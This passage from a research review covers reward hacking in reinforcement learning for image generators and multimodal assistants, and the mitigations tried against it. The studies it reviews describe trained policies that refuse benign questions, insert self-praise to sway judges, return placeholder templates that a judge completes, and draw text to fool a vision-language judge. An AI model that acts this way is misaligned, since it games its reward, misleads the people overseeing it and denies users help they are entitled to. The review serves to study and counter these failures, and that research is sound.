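ArtifactReward improved realism in all eight comparisons, but it lowered the aesthetic score whenever HPS was one of the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less saturated colours. If they are right, part of the aesthetic gain from HPS came from exaggerated colour.

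The results without ArtifactReward also complicate the claim that every reward led to hacking. In the 1-billion-parameter model, realism improved under every one of these rewards. That model's malformed objects may be faults the generator already had and the rewards failed to correct. Hong and colleagues' own measurements fit this reading, since ArtifactReward's score didn't rise meaningfully when they trained with the other rewards.

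The effect is clearer in the 7-billion-parameter model. Training with HPS raised its aesthetic score by 0.10 but lowered realism by 0.07 and slightly reduced the match with the prompt. ORM, the only generative reward model used in training, raised all three. However, the comparison covers only one generative reward model and one family of generators, and the ratings come from another vision-language model, not people.

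### Assistants that learn to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL assistants with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer benign questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, then with GRPO using an automatic reward.

The crudest reward, called outcome-only, uses a label for the question's risk and checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase. For a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a benign question, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. Suppose the assistant can't tell which kind it faces, and the probability that the question is risky is $q$. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

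$$3q - 1.5(1-q) \;>\; -3q + 1.5(1-q), \qquad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In the main training set, 234 of the 649 questions (36%) were risky. An assistant that refused every question would therefore earn an average of 0.12 points, and one that answered every question would lose 0.12. A wrong answer to a benign question earns as much as a right one because the reward doesn't measure correctness. A penalty of 0.01 per word also favours short responses.

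To measure hacking, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, as the reference judge. It received the picture, the question, the risk label and a reference answer, and labelled a response as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or gave a generic answer. Write $H$ for that label, $y_{\text{RL}}$ for the response after reinforcement learning and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ for the response before it. The reward hacking rate (RHR) and the newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) are

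$$\text{RHR} = P(H), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P\big(H \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

The second rate counts only questions on which the training reward went up. If $U$ stands for such an increase, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\text{NRFR}}{\text{RHR}} = \frac{P(U \mid H)}{P(U)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the reward increased more often on hacked responses than on responses in general. The ratio was above 1 for the smallest and largest assistants with two different rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because neither rate takes into account whether the earlier response was also a hack.

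Comparing the two responses directly gives better evidence. The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the later response scored lower.

### Larger assistants and better rewards

The next reward, called answer-aware, adds credit for using the same words as the reference answer. A response that contains a share $c$ of the reference's words earns an extra $3\sqrt{c}$ points, so a quarter of the words earns 1.5 and all of them earn 3. The points for refusing and answering also changed, but those changes alone would only raise the threshold for refusing from 0.33 to 0.36. The credit for matching the reference therefore probably caused most of the new reward's effect.

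A third reward adds a check on visual evidence. A vision-language model lists in advance the things visible in each picture, about 19 on average. The assistant earns points for mentioning them and loses points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. The table gives the reward hacking rate for each reward.

| Reward hacking rate (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
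| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Answer-aware with keyword evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger assistants hacked less with every reward. However, with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter assistant's responses were worse than before. A response can lose points without counting as a hack, for instance by becoming less specific. This assistant may also have started with better answers, which had more room to get worse. Its responses lost an average of 0.64 points out of 10, compared with 0.98 for the smallest assistant.

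With the answer-aware reward, average quality rose by less than half a point at every assistant size. But even in the best case, the 32-billion-parameter assistant, 26.4% of responses got worse.

The keyword check increased hacking at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. An assistant can satisfy it by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. With only 320 test questions, each of these differences could be due to chance, but all four go in the same direction.

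The smallest assistant's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1% when Yao and colleagues included borderline questions in training and testing. That reward gives 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it, so the assistant was learning the behavior that the reward favored.

In a separate experiment on questions about charts, a vision-language judge replaced the keyword check. It classified each response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in the image, and the reward depended on that label. Adding this judge to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

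Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checker, because they checked the safety questions with keywords and the charts with the vision-language judge. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which they also used to measure hacking afterwards, so an assistant that had learned to exploit the judge's errors could appear to hack less. The judge was the only generative reward in the study (the others follow fixed rules), and its benefit hasn't been independently confirmed.

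The reference judge also limits how far the other results can be trusted. It belongs to the same model family as the assistants, so it may make some of the same errors, and people didn't check its judgments on a large scale.

### Does the training algorithm matter?

Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms using a deliberately absurd reward that did not depend on the question. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1. Long responses also lost points.

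The algorithms were GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits.

| Reward hacking rate (%) | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53 at all three sizes | | |
| RLOO | 67–68 at all three sizes | | |
| DAPO | 67.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |

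Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more resistant because its normalisation reduces the effect of extreme rewards. Suppose one of eight responses contains the exact sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. GRPO gives the first response an advantage of 2.65, as it does for any lone high score in a group of eight, while RLOO gives it $5 - (-1) = 6$. But normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO normally includes it too and did about as badly as RLOO at the smallest size.

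They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But the policy could learn only the shortcut in this test, so an algorithm that learns more slowly would look safer. At the smallest size, GRPO raised its reward the slowest and RLOO the fastest. GRPO might reach the same result with more training, and a slow algorithm would also take longer to learn from a good reward.

### Pictures that mislead a vision-language judge

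The most direct evidence about generative judges comes from smaller experiments and case studies. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest, used the vision-language model LLaVA to describe each generated image. The reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt, which asked for an animal doing a human activity, such as a dolphin riding a bike.

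The images came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all also became more like cartoons or artwork. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that such scenes are usually cartoons in the generator's original training data. When the prompt asked for a particular number of animals, the generator learned to draw text instead of the right number of animals. LLaVA can recognise written words, so text in an image can influence its description. An object detector that only counts animals would be harder to mislead this way.

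A judge can also answer every question correctly and still reward a worse image. In Arena's work on FLUX.2-dev, Qwen3.6-27B answered about 18 yes/no questions per prompt about whether the image contained what the prompt asked for. The reward was the share answered "yes". When this was the only reward, the generator's images lost detail and sometimes left out the requested style or scenery. The best version trained this way won only 36.6% of comparisons with the original generator.

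Combining the checklist with the preference reward raised the figure to 58.9%, but the generator sometimes added objects that made a requested idea easier to recognise. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the shapes but also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. This could happen even if the judge read the image correctly, because a checklist of what should be present doesn't penalise additions.

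The researchers next added a reward that penalised unrequested content when the prompt called for strict adherence. They examined 205 failed images from the improved generator. The recurring faults were unrequested, garbled text and photographic realism where the prompt named another style, such as that of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow. They treat both as ways of exploiting the preference reward, which is a regression model.

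### Answers that flatter or rely on the judge

Assistants can influence a judge through what they write about themselves. In the clearest example with a generative visual judge, Zhou and colleagues trained an assistant that praised itself. They deliberately overtrained both the assistant and its judge, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But the praise also swayed GPT-4o, so the weakness isn't limited to an overtrained judge.

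The same problem occurs in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict what a software environment will return after an action. During training, the model can learn to insert self-praise into its predictions, which raises the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes another failure on a text task. The policy had to propose a scientific idea, which the judge compared with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to return a template with placeholders where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, then rose to nearly 1 by the eleventh, although the policy was no longer proposing ideas. The researchers discovered this only by reading responses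 that had received full marks.

The paper calls this a risk specific to generative reward models, because the policy relies on the judge's tendency to complete a text. Something similar could happen with images, since Gemini Robotics-ER described a grasp that never took place. In that case, though, no policy had learned to provoke the mistake.

A policy can exploit a judge without doing anything unusual if the judge already classifies failures as successes. In the nut-and-peg task, where the policy's reward rose although it never succeeded, Gumbsch and colleagues found that the judge marked success too early even in an ordinary demonstration. The simulated arm that lined up with its target from the camera's viewpoint likewise exploited missing depth information, which preference training could not have supplied.

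None of these studies trained the same policy against a generative judge and a regression model of equal accuracy, so they don't establish which kind is easier to exploit. They do show that a policy can exploit a generative judge's ability to read and complete text in some ways that may not work on a detector or an image encoder.

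## What reduces reward hacking, and at what cost?

Researchers can limit the damage from a flawed reward by restraining the policy, giving the judge cleaner images, improving the reward itself, or monitoring training and stopping it in time. Most of these measures slow training or need extra labels, and each guards against only some kinds of flaw.

### What a KL penalty does to an undeserved score

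The usual restraint is the KL penalty, and its effect follows from the training goal. For one prompt $x$, the goal can take this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$$\text{with}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

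The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so the goal is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two outputs, for which $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

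Suppose two images are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the judge overrates one of them by 0.2. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy makes that image 7.4 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is only 1.5 times as likely. An image that is really better by 0.2 gets the same factor, so the penalty holds back real improvement as much as hacking. The penalty works best when real differences in quality are larger than the judge's errors. At $\beta = 0.5$, a real advantage of 1.0 still multiplies the odds by 7.4.

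GRPO makes the penalty coefficient $\beta$ harder to choose. It divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$ but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient is roughly $\beta\sigma_R$. The penalty is therefore weakest when the images in a group have similar scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.5 acts like one of 0.05, and an undeserved 0.2 in reward multiplies an image's odds by 55.

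He et al. measured the downside of reducing reward hacking by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval's object checks. They did not use HPSv3 in training. They defined variety as the average distance, measured by a vision encoder, between images made from the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
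| No penalty, no division by $\sigma_R$ | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image ($\beta = 0.01$), no division by $\sigma_R$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The uniform penalty protected quality and variety, but the generator gained much less on GenEval. The penalty may mainly slow the gains, since a weak one needn't lower the final score. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) reports a GenEval score of 0.97 with a carefully tuned penalty of 0.001, compared with 0.94 without one.

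### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty to only about 10% of the images. To choose them, a program ranks each batch by the training reward and by two small auxiliary reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. If $w$ is the share of the batch that an image beats, its suspicion score is

$$U_i = w(R_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\hat R_{1,i}) + w(\hat R_{2,i})\big]$$

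An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary models scores 0.60. The images with the highest scores receive the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy when the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours images that are both good and unusual.

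GARDO matched the unpenalised GenEval score and recovered most of the loss on HPSv3, though it still scored below both the original generator and the uniformly penalised one. It also scored well on ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer, but those two models helped choose which images to penalise, so they aren't independent tests. In another experiment, generators trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten. GARDO's was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with a uniform penalty of 0.04. A strong uniform penalty evidently makes it hard for a generator to learn what the starting model can't do.

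Resetting the reference has a price, because the original model no longer holds the policy in place. If training reached the best policy before every reset, $k$ stages with a uniform penalty would give

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the undeserved 0.2 would multiply the odds by 1.5 after one stage and by 7.4 after five. GARDO therefore relies on the suspicion score to catch errors, but the score misses an error if the auxiliary models overrate the image too. He and colleagues name this dependence on other reward models as the main limitation. The main experiments used an object detector and a text recogniser as rewards, so they provide little evidence of how well GARDO would work with a vision-language judge.

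Training can also keep the policy close to real images. In their survey of GRPO for generation models, Liu and colleagues describe DDRL, which penalises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This penalty is large when the policy stops producing kinds of image that occur in the data, so it mainly guards against a loss of variety.

### Repairing the clipping

Flow-GRPO also clips its updates, to limit how much more likely a good step can become. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this limit almost never takes effect. Let $\Delta m$ be the distance that training has moved the centre of a step, $\eta_t\sqrt{h}$ the step's width and $\xi$ the random noise in it. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

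$$\log \rho = -\frac{\|\Delta m\|^2}{2\eta_t^2 h} - \frac{\Delta m\cdot\xi}{\eta_t\sqrt{h}}$$

The second term averages to zero, but the first is always negative once the centre has moved. In a latent with many numbers, the negative terms add up while the random ones largely cancel. If training moves the centre for each of 65,536 numbers by 2% of the step's width, the average of $\log\rho$ lies about 2.6 standard deviations below zero, so the ratio exceeds 1 in only about one step in 200.

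In Wang and colleagues' measurements of Flow-GRPO, the ratio never crossed the upper limit, so that limit never restrained updates that made well-scored steps more likely. The ratio often crossed the lower limit at the last step. Their method adds the missing amount back and multiplies by the step's width, which leaves only $-\Delta m\cdot\xi$. Gradients at different noise levels also differed in size by a factor of about 20, so the method reweights the steps. After the correction, the factor was about 2.5.

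They judged the results by averaging three reward models that they hadn't trained on, scaled so that the original generator scores 1.

| Generator and training reward | Training score, before → after repair | Held-out average, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, written text | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
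| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, written text | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

The repair barely lowered the training score and needs no extra model. It prevented most of the damage in the written-text runs, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 still lost 11% of its held-out score when trained on GenEval. Human raters who compared 100 pairs of images also preferred those from the repaired method. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the repaired Stable Diffusion runs and 0.0003 for the others. They say the different gradient sizes require this, but a lower learning rate can itself delay hacking, so the repair may not explain the whole difference in those runs.

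The fix counters large, overconfident updates, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct the reward model's mistakes. They suggest larger reward models to address those, though these slow training.

### Cleaner images for the judge

The noise that Flow-GRPO adds and the noise it removes balance only if the steps are infinitely small. Wang and Yu calculated what happens with ordinary steps. After a step from noise level $t$ to $t-h$, the total noise is

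$$\sqrt{\Big(t-h-\frac{\eta_t^2 h}{2t}\Big)^2 + \eta_t^2 h}\;\;\ge\;\; t-h$$

With ten equal steps and the noise setting that worked best in experiments, the step that should lower the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it only to 0.131. The excess remains as visible grain in the finished picture, which the judge then scores. Wang and Yu argue that this grain makes scores and rankings inaccurate. A judge could also mistake grain for fine detail and favour it, but they didn't test for that.

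Their sampler splits the scheduled noise between an old part and a fresh part:

$$z_{t-h} = (1-(t-h))\,\hat z_0 + (t-h)\Big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{a\pi}{2}\big)\,\hat\epsilon_\theta + \sin\!\big(\tfrac{a\pi}{2}\big)\,\xi\Big]$$

The setting $a$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the noise is fresh. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the total noise is always $t-h$. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code.

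FLUX.1-dev's PickScore rose from 22.06 to 24.25 with this sampler and to 23.90 with Flow-GRPO's. But PickScore was also the training reward, so a higher score could mean better images or more hacking. Wang and Yu write that the optimised images often contain too much detail, which they regard as a possible hack. Cleaner sampling removes one source of error from the reward, but by speeding up training, it may also lead the policy to exploit the judge's other errors sooner.

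### Flattening the top of the reward

A judge trained only to score good outputs above bad ones can give some good outputs far higher scores than other good ones. If the high-scoring outputs share a superficial feature, a policy will learn to produce that feature. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove these unusually high scores from a judge of generated videos.

Annotators marked each of 250,000 videos as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these labels, compared with 55% when they had to choose between two videos. A program then pairs any pass with any fail, even if the prompts differ, and trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It also pairs passes with each other. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a tie is

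$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. If they differ by 2, it rises to 1.13.

Training with ties barely changed the judge's accuracy, which was 78.3% with them and 77.6% without. Lian and colleagues then used each judge to train the video generator HunyuanVideo. Its score on a test of how realistic people look rose from 0.843 to 0.900 with the tie-trained judge and to 0.869 with the other. These scores come from automatic measures, and human raters might disagree. The main drawbacks are the need for labels and the loss of some information. A barely acceptable video and an excellent one have the same target, so the policy gains little reward for improving on an acceptable video.

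SoliReward adds its own output layer to a vision-language model. Lian and colleagues also trained a version that uses the "yes" token instead, as RewardDance does. This version judged physical plausibility and deformities correctly about 78.5% of the time on unfamiliar videos, compared with 80.1% for SoliReward. Its scores for fit to the prompt bunched at a few values, and its accuracy was only 31%, compared with 60% for SoliReward. An ordinary regression layer failed in the same way, so the bunching isn't specific to generative judges.

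The reward can also have a ceiling. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, set a target $T$ from the scores of real examples, such as genuine Japanese animation, and replace the raw score $R$ with

$$B(R) = -\eta\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(T-R)/\eta}\big), \qquad \frac{dB}{dR} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T-R}{\eta}\right)$$

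An extra point of raw score adds almost a full point to the reward when the score is well below the target, half a point at the target, and only 0.12 points at $2\eta$ above the target. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation would partly undo this reduction, so Weng and colleagues divide by a scale shared across groups.

They first trained a video generator with VADER, which sends gradients through the reward model as ReFL does. The ceiling lowered the strength of the animation style from 69.5 to 68.7 (59.3 before training) and raised the average of three quality ratings from 3.91 to 4.00. With Flow-GRPO, the ceiling strengthened the style, but that average fell from 3.95 to 3.94. Their judge is a small model that reads latents, so the ceiling still needs to be tested with a vision-language judge.

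### Updating the judge as the policy changes

If the judge stays fixed during reinforcement learning, the policy may stop producing the kinds of outputs the judge was trained on. Researchers can collect the policy's latest outputs, have people label them, and train the judge further on these labels before the next round. The new labels cover outputs that the judge currently scores too highly.

Updating the judge during training requires people to keep labelling throughout. It also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, so a rising reward curve is weaker evidence of progress. Replacing the people with another model is cheaper, but the judge inherits that model's blind spots. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The experiments by He, Wang, Lian,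 Weng and their respective colleagues all kept the judge fixed, so they provide no evidence on whether updating it would help an image or video generator.

### Replacing judgement with checks

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents RLR³, a method for training multimodal assistants that uses a program to check the parts of an answer that can be checked exactly. Each question has its own rubric. If a question asks what time a clock in a photograph shows, one criterion might be that the answer must be 10:10. A language model only copies out the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the target. When a criterion needs judgement, such as whether the explanation matches a reference, the language model awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

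The language model never receives the photograph, because it might work out the answer itself and attribute it to the response. It doesn't receive the target either when it extracts a value. A response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B on three datasets. The best run raised the model's average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the rubrics, since ordinary training that checked only the final answer reached 77.4 on the same dataset. Across the three datasets, RLR³ scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than ordinary training.

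Yu and colleagues' audit of the judge is more relevant to hacking. They constructed 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the judge gave them undeserved credit.

| Undeserved credit (%) | RLR³ | Image visible | Target visible | No exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
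| Written to fool the judge | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| *Accuracy on ordinary responses* | *95.0* | *94.9* | *94.6* | *95.3* |

Each safeguard reduced every kind of false positive, although some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have shown the improvement. The judge still gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses written to fool it. It did so more often on criteria with exact checks (21.4%) than on those that need judgement (13.7%), because a language model still has to find the values that the program compares.

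RLR³ needs questions with known answers, and several leading commercial or open models to write the rubrics. For image generators, exact checks cover even less of what people want. When Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train a generator on the accuracy of written text, the text grew until the scene around it had almost disappeared. An exact check is hard to exploit on what it measures, but it needs to be combined with other rewards, such as ArtifactReward for malformed objects.

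### Noticing when training goes wrong

A held-out judge is a reward model that scores the policy's outputs but doesn't influence training. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. This works only as far as the two judges make different errors. Write $X$ for true quality, $S$ for the errors they share, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the errors of each one alone:

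$$R_{\text{train}} = X + S + E_1, \qquad R_{\text{held-out}} = X + S + E_2$$

Suppose the training reward rises by 1.0, of which 0.3 is better quality, 0.5 is shared error and 0.2 is the training judge's own error. The held-out score then rises by 0.8, so most of the improvement looks real even though only 0.3 of it is. Two judges from the same model family are likely to have a large shared error $S$, since they were trained on much the same images and text.

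Different kinds of judge can also miss the same problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, all three held-out scores rose, including the one from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model. But the generator drew nearly identical faces from different random noise, often on badly proportioned bodies. Each judge scored one image at a time, so none could detect the repetition. A measure of variety across images, like the one He and colleagues used, would be better suited to detecting it.

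People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they can look at only a few outputs. With 100 paired comparisons and no ties, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so they can detect a collapse but not a slight decline. They use their time better by looking where the reward has risen most, which is the idea behind Yao and colleagues' newly rewarded failure rate. GARDO's suspicion score could also help them choose what to check.

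Early stopping keeps the version of the policy from just before the held-out score began to fall. It requires little beyond the extra scoring, but it ends any real improvement still under way. Choosing among many versions also makes the held-out score a target. Yu and colleagues saved a version every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the one with the best average on their 15 test benchmarks. They did the same for the baseline method, so the comparison is fair, but the 4.7-point gain is probably somewhat too high.

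### Which measures have researchers tested together?

The KL penalty has the broadest support, because several teams have found that it preserves image quality. Another team, Chang and colleagues, has also tested Pref-GRPO's win rates. The results for GARDO, GRPO-Guard, Wang and Yu's sampler, SoliReward, RLR³ and the reward ceiling come from the teams that proposed them.

Few of the experiments combine measures from different papers. Wang and Yu tested their sampler with and without a KL penalty, and Weng and colleagues used KL penalties alongside their ceiling. The GRPO-Guard and RLR³ experiments used no KL penalty, so it isn't clear how much either method would add to one. He and colleagues tested GARDO's selective penalty and resets together, so the contribution of each is unknown. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* discusses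 GRPO-Guard, Pref-GRPO and GARDO, but uses DanceGRPO as its baseline. A selective penalty, repaired clipping and cleaner sampling change different parts of the same algorithm, so one could train a generator with all three, but none of these papers reports doing so.
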